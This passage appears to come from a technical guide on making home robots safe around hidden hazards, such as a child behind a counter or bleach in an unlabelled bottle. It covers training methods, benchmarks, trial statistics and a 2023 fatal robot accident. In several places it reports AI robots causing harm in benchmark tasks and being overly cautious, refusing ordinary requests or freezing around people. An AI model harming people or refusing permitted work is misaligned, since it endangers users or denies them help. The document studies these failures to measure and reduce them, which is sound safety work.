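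Nobody has yet run these two systems in the same test. The 86% success rate for OcclusionCBF and the 5.3% collision rate for active inference come from different simulators, with different obstacles and speeds, so they can't show which system is safer.

It is better to choose by how severe the harm could be and what would be lost by waiting. A burn can scar a child for life, and slowing down at a counter takes a few seconds, so the kitchen robot should keep to the worst-case speed limit whenever it carries something hot. It can still use its probability estimates to choose a route and decide whether to look first. With an empty gripper and a soft, light body, the same robot could reasonably rely on those estimates and move faster. If the worst-case formula gives a speed limit of zero, the robot should leave the pan on the stove with the burner off until a person or another camera confirms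 that the floor is clear.

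## Training a policy to look and ask

A planner can work out whether testing a bottle is worth the time, but a vision-language-action model doesn't do that calculation, so it will test the bottle only if it was trained to. Most of its training consists of copying demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task, and people rarely demonstrate checks they don't need themselves.

### Why copying doesn't teach checking

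Suppose a demonstrator has filled 100 identical bottles, 95 with water and 5 with bleach, and there is descaler in a bucket. She steers the robot to empty the water bottles into the bucket and leave the bleach alone. She never tests a bottle because she knows what is in each one, but the robot's recordings don't include that knowledge. The policy that best fits the recordings therefore has a 95% chance of pouring out any bottle, whatever it contains.

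The table uses the earlier penalties of 200 points for releasing chlorine and 4 for leaving a bottle full. It also uses the earlier test, which gives a warning for 90% of dangerous bottles and 5% of safe ones.

| Behaviour over 100 bottles | Dangerous bottles poured | Safe bottles left full | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator who knows the contents | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Copy that pours 95% of the time | 4.75 | 4.75 | 970 |
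| Copy that always takes the likelier action | 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Robot that leaves every bottle | 0 | 95 | 400 |
| Robot that tests every bottle | 0.5 | 4.75 | 137, plus the tests |

Although the demonstrator made no mistakes, either copy loses more than twice as many points as a robot that leaves every bottle. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because even a million bottles would give the same 95-to-5 split and no example of a test.

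Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call this difference between teacher and student the imitation gap. They prove that a student free to learn any rule based on its own observations ends up with

student's action probabilities = average of the teacher's action probabilities over all states that look the same to the student

In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. One door gives 1 point but needs a code, which the agent can find only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two lose 2 points each, and the good one changes every time. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once. The student learns to pick one of the three at random, which loses two-thirds of a point on average, and never tries the code.

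Many developers first train a robot by copying and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. In the door example, this works worse than reinforcement learning alone, because the student has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. A robot that has learned to pour from every bottle would have similar difficulty discovering that a test is useful.

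The gap can also produce pointless caution. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a person who steers a robot around an obstacle that the robot can't sense. The robot then makes the same detour when there is no obstacle.

A teacher's extra knowledge does harm only when the student can't recover it from its own sensors, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. For example, a demonstrator who knows which pan is hot can teach a robot that has a thermal camera, because heat shows in the recordings, but not a robot that has only colour cameras.

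Newer training methods have the same limit. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the teacher information about how each recording continues, while the student has to act without it. The paper divides the gap between teacher and student into three parts: information available only from the future, information missing from the student's summary of the images, and the student's error in fitting the rest. Training the student for longer shrinks only the last part.

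### Demonstrating without inside knowledge

The most direct remedy is to limit the demonstrator to what the robot can sense. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a driving benchmark, includes a small test in which the goal can lie outside the learner's view. A learner that copied an expert who always knew the goal's location never learned to search, while one that copied an expert with the same limited view as its own quickly learned the best strategy.

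For the bottles, the builder could record demonstrations like this:

1. One person fills the bottles and doesn't tell the operator what is in them.
2. The operator steers the robot using only its camera images and sensor readings.
3. The operator tests each bottle, or asks the first person, and then pours or leaves it.
4. The recording stores the reading or the answer as part of the robot's observation.

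The reading now separates bottles that look alike, so the network can learn to pour after one result and stop after another. If only 5 in 100 bottles are dangerous, about four or five of every 100 demonstrations would show a correct warning. The builder can add more dangerous bottles to the demonstrations, because the operator follows the reading no matter how common those bottles are.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* that this way of working can be slow and unnatural, because an operator may have to look through the camera on the robot's wrist to demonstrate searching well. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), on language-model agents, proposes a compromise in which the teacher keeps its extra information but has to choose actions close to those of a teacher without it. In the kitchen, such a teacher could know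 which bottles hold bleach and still demonstrate the test.

### Using hidden knowledge to grade actions

A student can also benefit from a teacher's extra knowledge without always copying the teacher. Weihs and colleagues train a second network to predict the teacher's action from the student's observations. The student copies the teacher where this prediction is good and learns from rewards where it is poor. A rare hazard could weaken this method. The second network would predict pouring with 95% confidence, which is nearly right for every safe bottle, so the student would keep copying the pour in most of its training.

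Hu and colleagues use the extra information only to score actions. Their method, AAWR, copies recorded actions but gives each one the weight

weight = exp(A ÷ β)

where A is how much better the expected outcome is after that action than on average in the same situation, and β controls how strongly that matters. The networks that estimate A receive extra data, such as the target's true position. The policy that moves the robot receives only its ordinary sensors. Looking around can still earn a high score, because the estimate depends on what the policy will do next with its own limited view.

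In a simulated search, a student that copied a fully informed teacher got stuck at 80% success. The teacher always went straight to the object, so the student learned to approach the middle of the table and failed when the object was in a corner outside its view. AAWR learned to scan the table and reached 100%.

The team then hid toys among real shelves and cabinets. A learned search policy moved the wrist camera until a detector found the toy. Then π0, a general vision-language-action model, took over to grasp it. The table shows the share of toys grasped and the average number of steps.

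| Task | Learned search, then π0 | Fixed sweep of hiding places, then π0 | π0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, toy pineapple | 44%, 37 steps | 44%, 105 steps | 17%, 263 steps |
| Bookshelf, toy duck | 44%, 27 steps | 22%, 107 steps | 33%, 230 steps |
| Shelf and cabinet | 40%, 46 steps | 45%, 183 steps | 10%, 280 steps |
| Two shelves and cabinet | 50%, 43 steps | 30%, 297 steps | 20%, 253 steps |

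The fixed sweep grasped slightly more toys than the learned search in the third task, although the paper reports that the learned search did better than every alternative on every measure. The sweep is slow because it visits every hiding place, but a builder may want that thoroughness when a child may be hidden. The training rewarded finding a toy that was always there. There is usually nobody behind the counter, so a kitchen robot also has to learn when it has looked enough.

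### Rewards for reducing uncertainty about collisions

General rewards for reducing uncertainty ignore the task, as Hu and colleagues note. Hwang and colleagues, whose simulated robot pushes a box that blocks its own laser scanner, reward only a fall in uncertainty about collisions:

1. A network predicts 50 values that describe the range of possible future collisions, with earlier collisions counting for more. Their average is the risk, and their variance is the uncertainty.
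2. After each action, the software calculates how much the risk and the variance have changed.
3. Training makes actions that raise either number less likely, and gives the variance four times the weight of the risk.

The robot learned to shift sideways while pushing, which let it see past the box. The success rates in the next table are averages over three box sizes and two ways of placing obstacles, with 10,000 runs for each combination. A run succeeded if the box reached the goal without a collision.

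| Training | Average success | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 53% | 23–74% |
| With a fading map of earlier scans | 67% | 54–81% |
| Map and risk penalty | 68% | 58–85% |
| Map and variance penalty | 77% | 68–86% |
| Map and both penalties | 79% | 72–89% |
| Box made transparent to the scanner | 85% | 74–92% |

The variance penalty, which teaches the robot to look, contributed far more of the gain than the risk penalty. But the method credits each action only with the change in the next observation, so it gives little reward for a look that takes several steps to become useful. The network also learns to predict variance from simulated collisions. If no simulated kitchen has a child behind the counter, the network will predict low variance there, and the penalty will not push the robot to look.

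### Memory of earlier views

A robot without memory can't learn to carry the pan only after checking the floor. At the stove, its cameras record the same scene whether or not it has looked behind the counter, so it has to act the same way in both cases. Hu and colleagues describe the lack of memory as a basic limit of π0 and give their search policies a history of earlier observations.

The fading map in the pushing experiment is a simple form of memory, and by itself it raised average success from 53% to 67%. Other systems train a student policy to work out hidden facts from its recent history. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes a walking robot that learns about unknown obstacles by bumping into or touching them. That would be dangerous if the obstacle were a toddler, so memory of people has to come from cameras and other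 sensors that work at a distance.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language-action models to complete household tasks under a limit on unsafe behaviour. Unsafe acts include touching a lit stove, knocking over fragile objects, and hitting something the robot saw earlier but can't see now. The last category, which they call blind spots, penalises the robot for forgetting what it saw, but doesn't cover someone it has never seen.

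Training repeats three steps. The robot attempts tasks in simulation, and each violation costs 1 point. If the average cost is above the limit, the software raises a multiplier, λ, and if it is below, λ falls. The robot then learns to maximize

task reward − λ × safety cost

The table compares the result with two versions of FLaRe, an earlier training method. One version rewarded only task success, and the other subtracted a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

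| Task | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA cut the total cost by 83.58% compared with the first version and raised success by about 3 percentage points on average. The training scenes mattered as much as the method. When the team trained the same system in simple rooms without the hazards, its cost on the first task rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5%.

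The limit is very loose for a kitchen. The researchers set it at 20% of the violations committed by the version without safety training, or about 2.3 per attempt on the first task, whereas the earlier limit for the hot pan was one failure in a thousand trips. A limit that strict is hard to train with, because a thousand simulated trips would contain about one failure to learn from. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, states the problem with a separate limit for each type of violation, so a builder could at least be stricter about burns than about bumps. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. The team demonstrated one pick-up task on a real robot, with other software first converting the camera images into object positions.

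### Leaving room for obstacles the policy can't observe

Penalising collisions doesn't teach a robot to keep its distance. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars. The policy received the position and speed of the arm's tip and the goal's location, but nothing about the pillars. The pillars stood in nearly the same place every time, so the policy could learn roughly where they were, but their radius and small random movements stayed hidden.

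With a penalty only for collisions, the arm passed an average of 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar. Every collision-free path earns the same safety score, however narrow the gap, and each extra step loses points, so the best path skims the surface. Hao then added a penalty that starts 80 mm from the pillar and grows as the gap, d, shrinks:

proximity penalty = 1.5 × ((80 − d) ÷ 80)²

The average gap grew to 47.9 mm. Hao tested both policies with pillars whose radius was larger than the 30 mm used in training. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision.

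| Pillar radius | Collision penalty only | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 left the gap at 9.9 mm, and multiplying it by 50 widened the gap only to 17.3 mm. A policy given the pillars' positions but trained without the proximity penalty still hit the thickest pillars in 83% of attempts.

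The arm follows the same path whatever the pillar's radius, so a thicker pillar reduces the margin. The method also depends on the pillars staying roughly where they were, and Hao says it gives a policy that can't observe obstacles no basis for avoiding them in a new layout. Because a counter doesn't move, a builder could use a proximity penalty to teach the robot a wide route around the counter's hidden end, as long as the penalty applies whether or not a child is there in the simulation.

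### Instructions that name an absent object

Language models often invent an object that the task needs but the scene lacks, as the HEAL tests showed. If every training instruction names an object that is present, the robot never sees an example where the right response is "there is no trivet here". The builder can add such examples by pairing each ordinary scene with one where the object has been removed, keeping the instruction the same, and recording the robot as it searches for the object and then tells the owner it is missing.

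The imitation gap applies here too. Suppose the trivet is in a closed drawer half the time, and the demonstrator knows whether it is there. She opens the drawer if it is and says the trivet is missing if it isn't. The robot can't tell the two cases apart, so it learns to choose between these actions at random. To teach the robot to look, the demonstrator has to open the drawer every time, without knowing what is inside.

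Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by giving robots unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. FLaRe, trained only for success, had an average safety cost of 71.7, largely from repeated collisions. SafeVLA had a cost of 2.2 and often explored for a while before it stopped moving. Stopping is much safer than continuing to hit things, but if the robot doesn't explain why it stopped, its owner has to guess.

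### Measuring too much caution

A robot that never moves has no collisions, so a low safety cost means little without the success rate. In the SafeVLA comparison, the fixed penalty cut the safety cost by more than half on the hardest task, but success fell from 60.5% to 45%.

To count needless questions, testers need cases in which the robot already has the answer, such as a labelled bottle or a fresh reading:

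needless-question rate = questions asked in those cases ÷ number of those cases

Developers should judge a question by what the robot could have known before asking, not by the reply. If the robot asks about 100 unlabelled bottles and 95 turn out to hold water, none of those 95 questions was needless. Training that penalizes them would teach the robot to stop asking about the other five bottles too.

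Testers should similarly check whether the policy refuses ordinary requests, such as the *EmbodiSafety* cases where proceeding was right. They should count both spoken refusals and silent stops.

Slow work is easier to measure, by the time, steps or distance the robot takes on jobs where nothing is hidden. Hao's proximity penalty lengthened the arm's path by about 19%, and even with pillars of the original size, 5.7% of attempts did not reach the goal. Averaging only the successful runs would leave out those failures.

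The form of the safety signal also affects how cautious a robot becomes. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared two signals for training a wheeled robot in a simulated cluttered room. With a yes-or-no collision signal, the robot was safer but succeeded much less often than with a graded signal that showed how close it was to danger. Its safety cost (lower is safer) was 2.8 with the yes-or-no signal and 6.9 with the graded one, and its success rates were 31% and 54%.

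### Learned caution or a separate filter

Researchers disagree about whether a robot should learn caution during training or have a separate safety filter correct its motions. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as one goal to trade against others, so nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is moving. It instead adds a layer of explicit constraints to an existing model without retraining it.

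Supporters of learned caution reply that a filter can only correct a bad plan late. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the model on the outcomes that a network predicts for its actions, so the model can make mistakes without the robot carrying them out. Tayal and Nambi object that filters leave the original policy unchanged and don't help it do the task. Hao adds that a filter needs to know where the obstacle is, and the robot doesn't know this when the obstacle is hidden.

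ShieldVLA trains the robot to be cautious. A network estimates whether any course of action could still keep the robot safe. If so, the robot learns only from the task reward; otherwise, it learns only to get back to safety. A vision-language model provides the safety scores by rating images, including how much something blocks the view of an obstacle. A completely hidden obstacle would presumably get no such rating.

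The table compares ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, which Tayal and Nambi classify as a run-time filter. Success here means reaching the goal without any violations, and the second number is again the average safety cost.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | 22%, 2.7 | 18%, 1.3 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Driving through a cluttered room | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.9 |
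| Household navigation | 59%, 1.8 | 24%, 1.2 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 34%, 9.0 | 18%, 6.3 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Reaching past a cylinder | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.5 |

The filter had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every task but a lower success rate in four of the five. ShieldVLA had the highest success rate in every task. The paper claims an average cut in cost of 57%, but these figures give about 47% if each task counts equally. Training produced the best balance of success and cost, yet even the best policy failed or broke a safety rule in 32% to 68% of attempts. Nobody tested ShieldVLA with a filter added, which is the combination a builder would most want to know about.

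Hao's objection is weaker for a hidden floor than for a hidden pillar. OcclusionCBF treats every unseen area as a place someone could come from, so it doesn't need a child's location. A similar rule works for the bottle if the robot records what it hasn't checked. The filter can then block any pour without a recorded test result or reliable answer, even though it can't detect bleach.

A filter can't look or ask, which is why the robot in the antenna simulation by Vahs and colleagues rarely reached its goal when it had a filter but no information gathering. The kitchen robot therefore needs training to test bottles and look behind the counter, and a filter to enforce the speed limit and block unchecked pours. The filter should also run during training, with a penalty each time it steps in, so that the policy learns to check beforehand instead of relying on being stopped. After each retraining,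 the builder should see whether the filter steps in more often than before, since that may mean the new policy has stopped checking.

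## Testing a robot against hidden hazards

A robot that learned in training to look behind one counter may not look behind another. To find out, the builder has to test it in scenes where it can't tell at the start whether anything is wrong:

1. Take a row from the blind-spot inventory, such as "Is anyone behind the counter?", and define the risky step. For the pan, this is the point beyond which the robot could no longer stop for someone coming out. For the bottle, it is the moment the robot starts to pour.
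2. Build scenes that look the same from the stove, some with a child-sized dummy behind the counter and some with an empty floor. Add scenes with nothing hidden, such as an open floor or a labelled bottle, to catch needless checks.
3. Fix how often each kind of scene appears, for example 40% with a hidden dummy, 40% with a hidden but empty floor and 20% with nothing hidden. Draw the order at random and keep it from the person running the robot.
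4. Record whether the robot looked, asked, slowed, declined or went ahead before the risky step. A look counts only if the camera covered the hidden floor.
5. Record what followed, including contact, near misses, spills and whether the robot finished the job.

Harmless substitutes make most of these tests safe to run. Cool, dyed water can replace hot oil in the pan, and the dye marks whatever the oil would have burned. A solution of washing soda can replace bleach because it is also alkaline but gives off no chlorine when it meets acid. Tests of the thermal camera still need a hot pan, so testers should run those separately with nobody nearby.

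### Why one score is not enough

The table compares four invented robots, each making 100 trips past a hidden child and 100 past an empty floor. The figures are based on the earlier detector, which misses 20% of children and raises false alarms on 2% of empty floors. They also assume contact on 1% of the trips in which a robot carries the pan past a child.

| Robot | Expected contacts | Looked or declined, child there | Held the pan back, child there | Delivered the pan, floor empty |
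|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Never moves the pan | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Looks, then goes whatever it detects | 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Looks, then goes only if it detects nobody | 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 98% |

The robot that never looks has a 37% chance of finishing its 100 trips past the child without a contact, so it could get a perfect score if harm rate were the only measure. A caution score alone would rate the robot that never moves the pan as highly as the one that does the job properly. The third robot does well on both looking and delivery, and its failure shows up only in the fourth column.

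A robot can also have a low harm rate because it often fails to carry out tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine planning systems on 750 simulated household tasks, 300 of them safe ones for comparison. On detailed hazardous tasks, such as breaking a vase, a system called CoELA refused none but caused the harmful result in only 16% of cases, while ReAct refused 10% and caused it in 42%. CoELA's execution rate was 33%, against 74% for ReAct, so it probably did less harm because it was less able to carry out tasks of any kind.

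The newest benchmark here, RoboRisk, deals with part of this problem. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sort each run into harm, safe success or safe but incomplete. They also count potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, so the results depend less on luck. But 29 of the 92 simulated tasks call for a refusal, and any harmless run of those tasks counts as a safe success. A robot that never moved would therefore have a harm rate of zero and a safe success rate of about 32%.

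### What the benchmarks hide

Most tests of hazard awareness show or state the danger at the start. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series, for example, never requires the model to search for anything. The series began with *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which included questions based on hospital injury reports. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos and a task in which the model looks at an image and points to objects that a robot can handle within stated limits.

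| Benchmark | Size | Out of sight at the start | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 750 tasks | Contents of closed containers, but the instruction usually states the danger | Best system refused 10% of detailed hazardous tasks |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | 319 texts, 287 videos, 164 images | Nothing the model must look for | Models broke the stated limits on 39% to 75% of images |
| IS-Bench | 161 tasks | Some hazards, such as a stained plate in a cupboard | Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79%, and 43% safely |
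| IS-Bench with one robot camera | Apparently 17 tasks | Hazards that leave the robot's view | GPT-4o finished 59%, and none safely |
| SPOC | 25 tasks | Objects the task needs | o4-mini finished 28% safely with the rules stated, 1% without |
| RoboRisk | 92 simulated tasks, 13 physical | Sudden events, and facts from earlier rounds | Six current models caused harm in 9% to 77% of runs |

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks safety at the relevant moments during a task as well as at the end. For example, it records a failure if a robot puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards, even though the final scene looks fine. The robot may discover the dirt only when it opens the cupboard. However, five cameras cover the room, including one overhead, and no simulated people move around in it.

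In *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced those five cameras with one on the robot. The safe success rate of a plain GPT-4o planner fell from 21% to zero. Their system, SafeMem, keeps a map of the objects it has seen and how they relate. Its rate fell only from 67% to 59%. In one task, a pot placed on the stove hid a paper towel, and SafeMem moved the towel before lighting the burner. The researchers acknowledge that SafeMem can't infer hazards it has never observed, so its map would have no entry for a child who had been behind the counter all along.

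*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) hides the objects the robot needs rather than the hazards. GPT-5 mini finished 36% of 25 tasks safely when it could go straight to any object and 24% when it had to search, a difference of about three tasks. *SPOC* criticises SafeAgentBench for letting the robot go directly to a named object even though the benchmark doesn't tell the planner where the object is.

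RoboRisk tests situations closer to the kitchen example. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell towards the basket. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, and a person then asks it to put the pan in their hands. Thirty of the 92 simulated tasks involve sudden events like the cat's jump or hazards the robot must remember, like the hot pan. The models tested included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so the harm rates aren't explained by the models being old. The highest rate, 76.92%, equals 10 out of 13, which suggests that it comes from the physical tasks.

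None of the benchmarks in the table appears to require a robot to leave its route to look for a danger nobody has mentioned. HomeSafeBench, described earlier, makes a robot search a room, but inspection is the robot's only task, so a builder will have to write the counter test from scratch.

The studies also disagree about where robots go wrong. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o exactly which safety conditions to meet, the share it met rose from 61.5% to 91.2%, so they conclude that models go wrong mostly because they don't notice risks. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes a benchmark that scores perception, planning and execution separately, in which many agents perceive a hazard but still plan unsafely. Testers should therefore log separately whether the hazard appeared in the image, whether the robot reported it and whether the robot changed its plan.

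Google's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, scores whether a model refuses tasks beyond the robot's limits, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close, and asks for human help when the scene is uncertain, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*. Parada (2026) announced the test in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* but gave no scores.

Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's robot-planning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and let it resume only once the area was clear. A harder test would have the person walk behind a counter and sit down, to check whether the robot treats an area as clear just because it can no longer see anyone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini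 Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which seems to rule out relying on it alone for safety around the pan.

### Tests with dummies

Car testers have staged the hidden-child problem for years. In a test by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, a dummy the size of a seven-year-old comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h, its legs swinging. If the car doesn't brake, the middle of its front hits the dummy. Testers repeat the run with the car going faster each time, up to 60 km/h, and score whether it stops in time or how much it slows.

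The scene closely resembles the Santa Monica collision, but the testers set the car's approach speed, so the result measures how well the car brakes once the child appears, not whether it would have slowed for the parked cars beforehand. In the kitchen version, the robot has to choose its own speed. Testers can pull a dummy on a low trolley from behind the counter at 1.6 m/s and 3 m/s, timed for when the robot is closest to the hidden floor. In other trials, the dummy should sit still behind the counter or against the robot's wheels.

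The international standard ISO 19206-2 sets requirements for how pedestrian dummies appear to cameras and radar. These dummies are poor substitutes for children in other ways. They stand upright and don't hesitate or turn back. They are also at room temperature, so testing a robot with a thermal camera requires a heated dummy. They are designed to test detection, not to measure injuries.

To check that a robot can detect wheelchair users, testers should seat a dummy in a real wheelchair, because the frame and spokes affect laser and radar readings. They should use both manual and powered chairs and vary the dummy's posture and limbs. They should also invite wheelchair users to sessions where the robot's arms and wheels are switched off and only its detector runs.

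Similar sessions with children can show whether the dummy is a fair substitute. If the detector finds the dummy more easily than a real child, every later result will look too good. Small sessions can't rule this out. If the detector misses 10 of 100 children and 15 of 100 dummies, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take more than 900 independent images of each.

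### How many trials

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | Below 26% |
| 30 | Below 9.5% |
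| 100 | Below 3% |
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule applies separately to each group of people. If 270 of 300 clean trials used a standing adult and 30 used a crawling toddler, the toddler trials support a limit of 9.5% rather than 1%. Showing a 1% limit for each of six groups takes 1,800 clean trials, or 150 hours at five minutes each. To be 95% confident that all six limits hold at once, testers need about 480 clean trials per group.

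Repeating a test in the same scene adds less evidence of safety than testing in a new one. Li and colleagues ran each of four tasks ten times with SafeMem on a real robot arm, and all 40 runs were safe. If the runs were independent, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 7%. If repeats of a task were bound to give the same result, the runs count as only four trials, and the limit rises to about 53%. Testers should therefore change the counter, lighting, clothing and starting position between trials.

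Tests should also place a child dummy behind the counter far more often than children are there in real kitchens. At the earlier rate of 5%, the dummy would be there on only about 15 of 300 trips, and 15 trials without contact support an upper limit of only 18% on the risk of contact when a child is present. If the dummy is there on all 300 trips and the robot never touches it, that limit falls to 1%. Multiplying by 5% gives a limit of 0.05% per trip, half the earlier limit of 0.1%, though the 5% is itself a guess. Trials with an empty floor are in addition to these 300.

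A builder must also report every batch of trials. A robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the builder starts again after each failed batch without fixing anything, the chance of at least one batch without failures within ten attempts is 40%. If the builder changes the software, the earlier results apply only to the old version.

### From simulation to real sensors

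A simulator can produce thousands of scenes overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, but it may give the robot a perfect depth reading from a glass or a polished pan. Testers can reduce this problem by measuring how often the real sensors fail and adding those failures to the simulation. The simulated failures have to persist from frame to frame, as real ones do, or a second look will seem more reliable than it is.

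Tests can also miss delays if the simulator pauses while the model computes. In early tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds to review one proposed action, so they switched to faster models for that job. In a real kitchen, a toddler could cross the room in that time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists end-to-end timing on real robots as missing from current tests of timely safety responses.

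Simulation can also miss excessive caution. Zhu and colleagues found that some models worked smoothly in simulated scenes but became overly cautious around people in similar physical tests. A robot tuned only in simulation might therefore freeze whenever its owner enters the room.

To check a simulator, testers can run the same 50 scenes in simulation and with the real robot. If the simulator predicts a 2% failure rate and the real robot fails in six scenes (12%), the simulator is wrong. If the real robot never fails, that is weaker evidence that the simulator is right, because 50 trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Simulation is therefore best used to find failures, and any claimed failure rate should be based on physical trials.

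### Monitoring after release

A small first release limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. Suppose robots in 100 homes each make three trips a day with a hot pan. A month without a burn gives 9,000 trips and supports a burn rate below about 1 in 3,000 trips. At that rate, 10,000 homes could still have ten burns a day, so the builder should expand in stages and recalculate the limit on the burn rate before each stage.

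Burns are too rare to give early warning, so the builder should also count trips past a hidden area without looking, people detected inside the stopping gap, pours without a recorded test or answer, and interventions by the safety filter. These counts should be divided by a measure of use, such as trips past a hidden area, because a robot that is used more will have more of these events. If near misses rise from 40 in 10,000 trips before an update to 60 in 10,000 after it, the increase is about twice its standard error, which is enough to pause the update and investigate.

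The robot's own counts leave out anyone its detector missed. With the household's consent, people should review a random sample of recordings, including some from uneventful trips, or compare them with footage from a second camera. Owners should also have an easy way to report a near miss.

Sensors and homes also change after release. Grease builds up on a lens, and a baby who couldn't crawl in March may be crawling by June. The robot can check its camera each week against a printed target in a known place, and occasionally ask the owner who lives in or visits the home. If either check shows a change, the robot should return to its most cautious settings for hot pans until the builder has evidence that less cautious ones are safe in the new conditions.

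## Finding out after an injury what the robot perceived

Testing and monitoring can't prevent every injury. When a robot hurts someone, its builder needs to establish carefully what the robot perceived, because each kind of failure has a different remedy. Retraining a detector, for example, wouldn't help a person who was outside every sensor's view. News reports often explain what the robot "thought" before anyone has examined the evidence.

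An investigator can ask five questions in order. Suppose the kitchen robot has burned a child at the end of the counter.

1. **Was there a sensor that could detect a person in that place?** If the counter blocked every camera until the moment of contact, the robot needed another sensor or a lower speed.
2. **Did the sensor register anything?** Steam from the pan may have blurred the image.
3. **How did the software classify what the sensor registered?** The detector may have given the child's shoe a score of 0.4 and dropped it, or labelled the child as a bag.
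4. **What did the controller do with that classification?** It may have received "person" and braked too late.
5. **Had anyone bypassed a guard?** The owner may have found a way to switch off the speed limit near the counter.

A claim that a robot mistook a person for something else is an answer to the third question, so it makes sense only if the answers to the first two are both yes. The investigator should ask the fifth question in every case, because someone can bypass a guard on a robot that also has a poor detector.

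### The death in Goseong in 2023

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his forties at a pepper-sorting centre in Goseong, a county in South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The man worked for a company that installs such robots and was checking its sensor when the robot gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* reported an early police account that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* also attributed this view to the police.

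The Associated Press gave a different account on 9 November. In its story, published in Quartz as *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine. CBS News' version, *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), quotes an unnamed police official, who said security video showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands. The official said the box had probably triggered the machine and that this was "clearly not" a case of a robot confusing a human with a box.

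KOGO's *Worker Crushed To Death By Industrial Robot* (2023) still repeated the first version a day after the AP story, and AI Incident Database's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) reproduces a Telegraph article with the same claim. KOGO adds, citing the BBC, that the company had postponed a test of the robot from 6 to 8 November because of concerns about the sensor, so a sensor fault can't be ruled out. Both explanations come from the first days of the police inquiry, and no later official finding appears to be public.

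The reports don't identify the type of sensor, but machines like this often use a simple presence sensor. One kind shines a beam of light across the conveyor at a receiver. When something blocks the beam, the output changes from 0 to 1, and the program sends the gripper to where it expects a box. The output is 1 for a box, a man's arm, or a box in a man's hands. Such a sensor doesn't identify what blocked the beam, so it can't mistake a person for a box. The programmer has assumed that 1 always means "box", which is true only if nothing else can reach the beam.

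The table applies the five questions to the public accounts.

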